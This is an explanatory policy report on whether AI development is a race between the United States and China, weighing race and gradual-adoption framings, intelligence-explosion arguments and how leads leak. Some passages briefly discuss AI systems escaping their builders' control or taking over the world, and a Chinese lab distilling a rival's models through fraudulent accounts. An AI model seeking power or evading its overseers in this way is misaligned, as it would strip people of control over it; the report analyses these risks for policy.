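# Is AI Development a Race? The Race Framing and the Gradual Diffusion Model as Guides to Policy

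## What does it mean to call AI development a race?

Governments, companies and commentators often describe AI development as a race, usually between the United States and China. In its full form, this description includes the prediction that one party will reach a decisive achievement first, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gain a lasting advantage over the others as a result. A rival school of thought treats AI as a technology broadly like electricity. On that view, AI affects wealth, power and safety gradually, as firms, public bodies and households adopt it, and being first to build a given system makes fairly little difference.

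The Trump administration has made the race view official. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the sentence "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (annotated in the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy*, 2025). When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

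Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accepts that the two countries compete but thinks Washington is preparing for the wrong kind of race. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he writes that national-security circles expect a sprint to AGI that ends within a few years, while he thinks a marathon of adoption is more likely. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a finish line. They write in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

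### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. There is no agreed test for it, and some definitions are more demanding than others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), by two of the same three writers, requires this in every cognitive domain. The term has long been associated with military uses. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, quotes a 1997 definition from discussions of international security, which covered systems usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations.

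Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. But Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he prefers "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general, according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. An American official who speaks of winning superintelligence may therefore just mean winning AI.

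A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use but that brings its full benefits only after they reorganise around it. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School, gives electricity and telecommunications as past examples and says that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably. People can believe both that AI is a general-purpose technology and that AGI is near. The disagreement is over whether building AGI would by itself change who holds power, before industries have reorganised around it.

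### What a race requires

To call AI development a race, in the strict sense, is to claim that it has an endpoint, that the prize depends on who gets there first, and that speed is the best way to win. Competition for a patent is about as close to this kind of race as economic life comes. It ends when somebody files, and only that party gets the right, so each laboratory's best move is to hurry.

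The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by its motive. A country races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI aim mainly at building AGI sooner than anyone else. They also say a race must have an endpoint. Countries compete over national income indefinitely, so "there is no GDP race". On their account, an AI race could end with one country gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals. Without such an advantage, the loser is worse off but can still catch up, so there is much less reason to fear losing.

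The two philosophers allow that the endpoint need not be AGI, since any AI powerful enough to confer the advantage would do. Nobody knows in advance how powerful that is, so nobody knows where the finish line lies. The Action Plan compared the contest to the space race, which had a clear goal. President Kennedy named the Moon as that goal in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put both the first satellite and the first man into orbit, and the whole world could see who landed there. In *Beyond the Space Race*, the former US diplomat Max Scott contrasts clear milestones such as orbits and landings with AI development, where developers improve their systems continuously and may reach AGI by degrees. Rendall and colleagues cite researchers who argued in 2023, and others who argued in *Nature* in 2026, that AI of human-level generality already exists. If they are right, AGI by their definition has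 arrived without giving anyone dominance, so the endpoint must lie further on.

Experts also disagree about what the winner of an AI race would gain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides their views into three groups. Adherents of a "dominance doctrine" expect the first builder of superintelligence to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else, chiefly because AI that speeds up AI research would turn a small lead into an insurmountable one. Adherents of a "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without any one country prevailing militarily. Kapoor and Narayanan's gradual view fits most easily in this group. Adherents of an "extinction doctrine" expect progress to be as fast as the dominance group does, but think the builders would lose control. On this view, nobody wins by reaching superintelligence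 first, and rushing toward it makes extinction more likely.

Even if a race has an endpoint and a prize, speed might be a poor strategy. A front-runner whose methods leak quickly gains little from being months ahead. A country can also lead in invention and still fall behind in use. In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread innovations through the economy, and argued that China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower by the second measure. Ding's marathon therefore keeps the word "race" but drops most of what the strict sense requires, because an economy never finishes adopting AI and a country in second place keeps whatever it has gained.

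An arms race, by contrast, has no finish line. Each side builds because the other does, and the contest stops when they agree to end it, when one of them can no longer pay, or when they fight. Scholars of international relations trace many such contests to the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, so both arm and neither is safer. States in an arms race can settle for parity, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated equal ceilings on long-range missiles and bombers. A government that believes the winner will gain a decisive advantage has far less reason to accept parity. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race to AGI would combine the two kinds of race. They argue that it would bring the old dangers of arms races, that the rival gets ahead or that war breaks out, and add the new danger that humanity loses control of what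 it builds.

Ordinary commercial competition is different again. The Bennett School essay describes the leading AI companies as being in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and calls it tempting but misleading to apply that picture to countries. When one firm gains a customer, a rival usually loses out. But a country whose hospitals run on a foreign model still gets better hospitals, though it also becomes dependent in a way its government may dislike.

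### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that the United States is in an AI race with China may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that both countries are trying to reach the same endpoint first. The second is that racing is the best course for a country that races. The third is that governments that describe the situation as a race choose better policies than those that don't.

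People hold these claims in different combinations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that they did not believe a race to AGI was under way, although the rhetoric had moved in that direction. Most of their paper is about whether starting one would be wise. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a scenario of a US-China race to AGI that year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe them as predicting a race without endorsing it. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that the race narrative had taken hold in the United States, but that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

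The claim about interest is also ambiguous. It could mean that racing serves the United States or that it serves the world, which might be true if, for instance, liberal democracies are less likely than authoritarian governments to abuse a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish these claims and argue mainly about national self-interest, which is easier for an advocate of racing to defend. Even where racing is beneficial, calling AI development a race could be bad policy, because a rival that hears a president announce a race has a reason to speed up.

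### Three things called diffusion

"Diffusion", the other side's term in this debate, is also overworked. In economics it means adoption, the spread of a technology among the firms, public bodies and people of an economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk by Narayanan based on joint work with Kapoor, illustrates the stages from method to adoption with one example. Large language models are the underlying method, an AI code editor is a product built on it, and individuals who make simple apps with such tools are early adopters. Deeper adaptation comes later. Talk of a race to AGI is almost entirely about the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor say that to view AI as normal "is not to understate its impact", as quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025).

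Security officials who worry about diffusion mean a different process, the spread of technical knowledge or capability from a leading developer to its rivals, which is more clearly called leakage. The best-known alarm came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model trained on Nvidia chips with specifications reduced for the Chinese market. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, found that US officials treated such chips as a chokepoint and DeepSeek as proof of leakage through it.

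The third process is stack export, the sale of a country's chips, cloud services and models abroad so that others depend on them. All three processes appear in the White House's own summary. *America's AI Action Plan* aims to increase Americans' use of AI, get other countries to adopt American systems, and stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. These aims can conflict, because a rival might obtain any chip sold abroad to build dependence.

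The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 was, despite its name, a rule about chip exports. It limited how many advanced chips buyers in different groups of countries could obtain, and did not address whether an American hospital or a German factory used AI well. The Trump administration rescinded it that spring. Janet Egan of CNAS, commenting on the Action Plan, described the change as a shift from restriction towards promoting the "diffusion of the full AI tech stack". Her short comment thus uses "diffusion" for both a policy of rationing chips and a policy of selling them. From here on, this report uses "diffusion" to mean only adoption.

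### How the framing developed

The official language of competition is older than the present generation of AI systems, and its object has changed several times.

- In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set 2030 as the date by which China should become the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan came with targets for the size of the AI industry.
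- In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress had created and that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, reported that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era.
- In 2024 the endpoint arrived. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June that the free world's survival would be at stake in the race to AGI. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.
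- In January 2025 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling DeepSeek's release AI's "Sputnik moment". The Action Plan followed in July.
- In July 2026 Trump told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", in the version that IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) carried. After his remarks in Ireland and at the United Nations that September, he said at the White House that the contest with China would have only a winner and a loser. He gave no date or conditions for winning, as MK.ru's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), a Russian news report, noted.

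The 2024 commission named a specific goal, but the Action Plan's introduction does not. It says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That claim is about size and how many others use American technology, so under the strict conditions it describes something closer to a contest for market share than to a race. Trump's 2026 statements again describe a single winner but don't specify what the winner would have to achieve. Meanwhile, the two governments kept talking. In late September the White House announced that they had agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, and Liu and Widder expected the dialogue to continue when the presidents met in Shenzhen in November.

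### How to judge a framing

A framing is useful for policy if its premises are true, it helps a government choose between courses of action, and the harm from its side effects does not outweigh the benefit of its guidance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out four premises of the race framing. AGI, or something like it, must be feasible soon. Controlling it while competitors do not must confer a decisive strategic advantage. A country's safety and prosperity must depend heavily on who holds that advantage. Some other party must already be racing or be likely to start. The case for racing requires all four premises, so evidence against any one of them weakens it. The gradual view assumes that adoption takes years or decades and that harms arrive no faster than benefits, and these premises need the same scrutiny.

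A framing does not always help in choosing between policies. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, someone convinced that AI development is a race has two clear priorities, which are to avoid anything that slows their own side's frontier AI and to slow the competitor's. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expressed both in August 2026 when he praised "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. On chips, though, the desire to stay ahead has supported opposite policies. Egan notes that the Biden administration restricted chip exports to protect American leadership, and that its successor promotes exports of the whole AI stack for the same purpose. On some other questions, the choice of framing hardly matters. The Action Plan talks of dominance, yet it identifies "limited and slow adoption" as the bottleneck to AI's potential,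 and Ding could have written the same. The framings differ most over regulation and over pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, alone or by agreement.

Critics say that calling AI development a race has side effects. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal study, alleges that officials and companies use the race to argue against rules at home. Chatham House, the London institute, warned in 2023 that assuming a race leaves little room to ask whether winning it would be good. It also criticised the national AI rankings that governments use to gauge their progress, one of which gave equal weight to whether a country had an AI strategy and how many of its people used the internet. The Bennett School essay adds that, for countries other than the two leaders, the metaphor turns a decision about supply chains and public services into a decision about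 which side to take. The gradual framing could also mislead, by leaving a government unprepared for a sudden harm.

Liu and Widder make the most far-reaching charge, that the race framing produces its own evidence. They compared how the US government, Chinese state media and online publics in both countries discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1 appeared. American export controls had led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China. When DeepSeek did well with it, American officials took the result as grounds for more controls, while Chinese state media concluded that the blockade had failed and that Chinese firms should innovate on their own. In each country, they argue, officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, which people later cite as proof of the race. Because the study covers only what people said, it is good evidence of how officials justified their decisions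 but weak evidence about whether the rivalry is real, though a race may develop if both governments spend for long enough as though they were already in one.

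## Would the first to build general AI gain a lasting lead?

The case for racing to AGI rests partly on the premise that whoever builds it first gains a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay collection *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) makes the best-known argument that the loser could not catch up. Anthropic wants democracies to hold a lead for similar reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) how much good powerful AI could do if people manage the risks. The physicist Max Tegmark notes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call the strategy for building AGI first the "entente", while others privately call it "crush China". Tegmark thinks the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American interests.

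### From automated research to dominance

Aschenbrenner argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence* that AI would only have to do the job of an AI researcher for progress to accelerate. That job consists of reading papers, thinking of experiments, coding them and interpreting the results, none of which requires a robot or a biology laboratory. He thought that AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. When he wrote, a leading AI company had a few hundred researchers. He calculated that the chips he expected to exist by 2027 could run the equivalent of about 100 million, and that these AI researchers could soon be made to think at least ten times as fast as people do.

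These automated researchers would improve the algorithms behind AI, including their own. This is recursive self-improvement, in which each better AI system speeds up the development of the next. Aschenbrenner measures progress in factors of ten of "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. By his estimate, human researchers gain half a factor of ten a year, which makes algorithms about three times as efficient. Automated researchers could fit ten years of such gains into one and make algorithms 100,000 times as efficient. He equates that with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to a preschooler becoming a bright high-school student. The new step would start from systems already as good as expert researchers.

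A country that entered this process slightly before its rival would soon have far better AI. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another of the essays, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "mere months" could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones. The leader would then use the superhuman systems to develop weapons. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, and compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Robot factories would add to the advantage by producing vast numbers of drones and missile interceptors, and they might raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year.

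Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for safety reasons. He thinks that in the middle of an intelligence explosion, builders may have to pause for six months or divert much of their computing power to make sure they can control their systems. He expects that they could do this with a two-year lead, but that with only two months they would press on for fear of their rival. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for rules on safety and proliferation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contains a milder version of the argument. The company expects that in a close race, laboratories would release models without prudent testing and governments would put off regulation for fear of falling behind.

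However, a company can't rely on its country's lead when deciding whether to slow down. American laboratories also compete with each other, and they change places on the leaderboards every month, according to the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. If the best American laboratory is two years ahead of China but two months ahead of its nearest American rival, it can delay for only two months before that rival catches up. To use the rest of the margin, all the American laboratories would have to slow down together. That would take regulation or an agreement, which are the measures that people who invoke the race oppose most often.

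### How much a few months are worth

The speed of progress matters so much to the argument because faster progress makes the same delay a larger gap in capability. If capability doubles every d months and the follower reaches each level L months after the leader, the leader's capability is 2^(L/d) times the follower's.

| Follower's lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
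|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 64 times | about 17 million times |

People who agree exactly on how far behind China is may still disagree about how much the gap matters, if they expect capability to grow at different rates. Someone who thinks it doubles every year can regard a four-month lead as a commercial detail, while someone who expects it to double every month has to take the same lead very seriously. By Aschenbrenner's own figures for algorithms alone, a four-month lead amounted to a factor of about 1.5 when he wrote, and would amount to a factor of about 46 during the explosion he predicted.

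These multiples are hard to translate into military or economic power. On Aschenbrenner's scale, a factor of 46 in effective compute is a third of the way from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the leader's systems would be ahead of the follower's by roughly a third of the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. That is a large gap in ability, but whether it would let one nuclear-armed state dominate another depends on what the extra ability can be used for.

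The formula also gives the size of the lead only while the pace of progress stays constant. Suppose that capability doubles every four months and the follower is four months behind, so the leader is 2 times as capable. Self-improvement then cuts the leader's doubling time to one month for a year, after which the easy gains run out and the old pace returns. The follower goes through the same year four months later. The leader's advantage rises from 2 times to 16 times over the first four months, stays there for eight months, and falls back to 2 times over the next four. The larger lead disappears because the follower goes through the same period of self-improvement, even though no secrets leak and the follower stays four months behind throughout.

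Arbel and Tokson reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. Unless the returns to self-improvement are exponential, they write, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. A temporary burst of progress therefore puts the leader ahead for perhaps a year. The lead lasts only if the leader uses that time to stop the follower from ever completing the same process, or if the lag between them grows.

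The lag could well grow. If a shortage of chips made the follower take 24 months to do what the leader did in 12, a 4-month gap at the start would become a 16-month gap by the end. Anthropic expects something like this. A laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments, and so discovers more improvements to its algorithms. The company argues that as models do more of the research, an advantage in chips will compound into "a durable lead in AI itself". Leakage of the leader's results shortens the lag. The case for a lasting lead therefore depends on how fast AI can improve itself and how well the leader can keep the results secret.

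### Is AI accelerating its own development?

Aschenbrenner claims that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster, and calls this conservative. The assumption is less demanding than it looks, since it holds if each tenfold increase in effort raises the pace by about 47 per cent. But it also requires that additional effort keep helping. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and automated researchers would have no more chips than human ones. If experiments are the main constraint, most of the 100 million automated researchers would be waiting for chips.

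Aschenbrenner regards this as the most important objection. He answers that automated researchers would use the same chips at least ten times as efficiently, because they would test ideas on small models first, choose experiments with better judgement and make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would by itself cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of three to ten. Perhaps the most compelling version of the objection, he thought, came from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that if extra research effort were so valuable, the tens of thousands of academics already doing machine-learning research should contribute more to the leading laboratories' progress than they do.

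Another obstacle is the part of research that AI cannot yet do. If AI did 70 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 3.3 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to take over 90 per cent of the work. Aschenbrenner accepts that the last 10 per cent may be especially hard to automate, but he thinks this would delay the acceleration by only a couple of years, to about 2028.

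Even a large acceleration might not last. If the first doubling of capability takes four months and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into sixteen months, and progress would accelerate until it hit some physical limit. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, progress would slow from the start, however many automated researchers there were. Good ideas usually get harder to find. Aschenbrenner agrees, but he reads the evidence as favouring acceleration and thinks the jump from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would outweigh diminishing returns for at least several factors of ten.

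Arbel and Tokson draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that under AI's "scaling laws", the measured relationship between computing power and performance, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying computing power. This is a good reason to doubt that a 16-fold lead in effective compute would amount to a 16-fold lead in practice. It is a weaker reason to doubt the intelligence explosion, because Aschenbrenner already measures progress in multiples of effective compute. To refute him, critics would have to show that automated researchers could not keep multiplying it.

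AI contributes to AI research in 2026. Anthropic writes that developers increasingly use AI to speed up the development of new models, and Rendall and colleagues think the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the self-reinforcing cycle. Aschenbrenner predicts heavy use of this kind for 2026 and 2027, but it would also fit a more modest account in which AI does most of the coding while people, chips and experiments still limit the speed of progress. The doubling time would help distinguish the two accounts. On Aschenbrenner's, it should get shorter with each generation of models, by more than the growth in spending on chips can explain.

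Many specialists take the possibility seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are forecasts of a process that nobody surveyed had seen happen. Aschenbrenner's own record is mixed. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compared his dated forecasts with later events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The inputs to an intelligence explosion have thus developed roughly as he predicted, which makes the explosion more plausible, but how large the returns will be is still unknown.

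### How a lead leaks away

Arbel and Tokson describe several ways a leader's knowledge reaches its rivals. The simplest is publication. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Knowledge also spreads through open models. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model Meta had released, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

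A follower can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. Arbel and Tokson also report that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its models.

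In their main example, rivals benefited from a release without needing to copy it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that extra computation at that stage would produce new abilities, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it would work on a large scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors could concentrate on it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

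Arbel and Tokson conclude from cases like these that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it too. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't show that the gap will close, because a follower could match every advance through leakage and still stay four months behind. With that lag, the leader's advantage is small if capability doubles every year, but 16-fold if it doubles every month. The interval between o1 and R1 is therefore weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner than it first appears.

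These cases are also hard to apply to an intelligence explosion, because publication, open models and distillation all require the leader to release something. A laboratory that had automated its own research might keep its best model to itself for months and use it to build the next one. Rivals would have none of the model's answers to train on and no public release to learn from, so they could find out which approach had worked only through spies or staff who changed jobs.

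Arbel and Tokson think espionage would be easier than it was with nuclear weapons, because AI models sit in networked data centres owned by private companies, often with security too weak to stop a determined state. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner also called it essentially trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories, and thought the key algorithmic ideas could be passed on in a one-hour call. He warned that the laboratories would leak the breakthroughs behind AGI within 12 to 24 months unless they tightened their security drastically. Stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system, would help China even more. It would then have its own automated researcher, and by taking fewer precautions it might get through the intelligence explosion faster than the United States. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a decisive lead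 therefore depends on much tighter security, which by his own account the laboratories did not have in 2024.

A country that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run them. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run about a tenth as many copies of the same automated researcher, and it would start falling behind again from the moment of the theft. This matters because technical leads have lasted longest in chips. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, as technologies in which one side has kept its lead for decades. Both depend on huge capital investment, industrial capacity and practical skill that nobody can fully write down. AI methods, by contrast, spread through papers, paid access to models and the hiring of rivals' researchers.

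Frontier AI combines the two, because its algorithms leak quickly but run on chips that followers find very hard to copy. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which forecast that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study it cites estimated that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. (The discussion of security policy below covers how well such controls work.) Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate instead of following. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms also takes a lot of computing power. If Anthropic is right, a leader can stay ahead for as long as it has the advantage in chips, even if its ideas leak quickly.

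### What measured lags show

Estimates of how far China is behind the United States have varied a good deal. In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that the Chinese model Yi-Large had reached about the level of GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by four months. In May 2026 Anthropic put American systems "at least several months" ahead but said such estimates are uncertain. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, puts the lead at two to three months, down from more than a year, but cites no source for the figure.

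If capability doubled every four months, a lag of two to three months would leave the leader 1.4 to 1.7 times ahead. Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and prevented distillation. At the same doubling rate, they would be 8 to 64 times ahead. That lead is a projection by a company that competes with the Chinese laboratories and would gain from the restrictions it recommends. Others can check the mechanism it proposes, because the lag should lengthen if the restrictions tighten.

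Comparisons of this kind measure a lead by public release dates. They leave out the time when the leader had a model but had not released it, which is the period that matters most for self-improvement. OpenAI's staff had o1 before its release in September 2024, so they had it more than four months before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek also had R1 before releasing it, and only someone with inside knowledge of both companies could say which delay was longer.

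The comparisons also leave out how the follower built its model. A laboratory that relied partly on distillation has shown that it can stay close behind a leader whose models it can query, but not that it could keep up if the leader withdrew them. R1 is stronger evidence of independent ability than a distilled copy would be, because OpenAI had kept its methods secret. The lag between two models is also a poor measure of how many people each country can serve with them, or how many automated researchers it could run. The number of chips is a better guide to both. The measured lags thus show that Chinese laboratories have stayed within reach under the conditions of the past two years, but an intelligence explosion behind closed doors would change most of those conditions.

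### From better AI to power

A country that gained a large lead in AI and kept it for a year would still have to convert better AI into power over others. The Gulf War comparison suggests how long a lead would have to last for this. If a century of military progress takes about a decade, each year's lead is worth about ten years of technology. A lead of two to three years would give the leader the advantage that the coalition had over Iraq. A four-month lead would be worth a little over three years of technology, a gap that armed forces routinely cope with.

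Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of only months could be decisive therefore needs a different mechanism. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to win before anyone had built new weapons in large numbers, for example by shutting down the other side's armed forces with superhuman hacking or by threatening its leaders with small swarms of drones. This is a claim about what intelligence can do with existing equipment. The Gulf War doesn't support this claim, because the coalition won with weapons it had spent decades developing and already had in its arsenals.

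Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A state that can destroy its attacker's cities even after losing a war is very hard to dominate, so a decisive advantage over China would require a way around its nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably provide one. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones could sabotage the weapons, and thousands of interceptors could meet each missile that got through. As an example of what missile defence can already do, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. That was a great success against conventional warheads, but if the missiles had been nuclear, the 1 per cent that were not stopped would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

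The same arithmetic applies to a surprise attack. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, independently, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 5 per cent. An attacker would want far better odds than that, and would need to know it had them without ever having tried the attack. The defender could meanwhile add decoys, move its launchers more often or build more of them. The political scientist James Fearon made the case for such countermeasures in a 2025 RAND chapter and, according to Rendall and colleagues, thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which limits what even superhuman hackers could do.

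Rendall and colleagues are unwilling to rely on this. They suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning against certainty, but it applies equally to a government that counts on a decisive advantage and to one that dismisses it. Belief in such an advantage could also do harm even if it were false. A state that feared it was about to lose its deterrent might be quick to use its weapons in a crisis. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. A rival therefore has most reason to attack during the leader's window of advantage.

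Arbel and Tokson argue that to make its advantage last, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's capacity for AI research and monitor it forever. Alternatively, it could threaten annihilation so credibly that the rival submitted permanently. They call such a preemptive attack a moral abomination, and think that politicians who mean this by "winning" should say so. Most politicians who talk of winning probably do not mean this. Without some such act, the follower completes the same development later and the leader's advantage shrinks again, as in the worked example.

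Economic dominance would come more slowly. Suppose that AI raises the leader's growth to 30 per cent a year while the follower's economy grows by 3 per cent. The leader's economy would gain 8 per cent relative to the follower's after four months and 59 per cent after two years. The gap would stop widening once the follower's economy grew as fast. A 59 per cent gain would greatly affect the balance of power, but large countries have coexisted with economies more than one and a half times the size of their own without being ruled by them. To "trounce" the rest within a decade, as Aschenbrenner predicts, the leader would have to prevent the others from matching its growth for most of that time.

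It would also need factories and electricity. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training clusters to need 100 gigawatts, and thought power would constrain them more than chips would. He wrote that China had built about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. (Arbel and Tokson say China built more than that in 2024 alone, which looks like a mistake.) China also accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations, according to The Cipher Brief. The country with the best models may therefore be less able than its rival to turn designs into drones, machines and power stations. That would give the follower time, but it would not help a follower without comparable designs to build from.

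The leader may not be able to rely on customers becoming dependent on its systems. Some digital markets reward the first company to enter them. People join the social network that their friends use, for example, so a rival with a better product struggles to attract them. Arbel and Tokson find little of this effect in AI. Many users switch between models according to price and convenience, and a senior Google engineer wrote an internal memo entitled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". These customers also care about speed, cost and reliability, so the best model does not automatically win them. The Cipher Brief reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, although American laboratories had better ones.

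Downloads are a poor measure of dependence, however. Anthropic says companies adopt open Chinese models less than the leading closed American ones. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that there are strong arguments on both sides and that some suppliers may yet find lasting advantages. A business that has built its records, security checks and staff training around one supplier's AI agents would pay much more to switch than someone who uses a chatbot. So far, though, releasing a model first has not been enough to keep customers.

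All these routes to dominance also depend on the builder staying in control. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei asked readers to imagine powerful AI as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel laureates. He wrote that this country, meaning the AI systems themselves, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to (quoted in Fortune, 2026). People who expect superintelligence to give its owner great power have more reason to ask whether the owner can control it.

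### A lead worth having

Arbel and Tokson consider an American lead worth having, but not qualitatively different from a lead in any other competitive global industry. Anthropic, one of the firmest advocates of staying ahead, thinks a lead is far more important than they do, but agrees that there is no finish line. It objects to the word "race" because the word suggests that one side will at some point win conclusively. Anthropic expects an ongoing contest instead, and does not claim that getting to AGI first would settle it.

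The comparison with other industries seems to understate the importance of a short lead. A car company that is six months ahead sells more cars, but a short lead in AI can decide whether defenders or attackers are first to see a country's weak points. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities in software and combine them into attacks without human help. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in the whole of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. Bugs that defenders fix during the lead stay fixed, but once the follower has such a model too, both sides begin looking for the bugs that remain.

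## Is China racing towards the same goal?

A race requires at least two competitors pursuing the same goal. American officials name China as the other competitor, so the race framing depends on what the Chinese government and Chinese companies are trying to build. China clearly wants to be a leader in AI, but that doesn't establish that it is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before the United States, and its published plans mostly concern other goals.

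### What Beijing has planned

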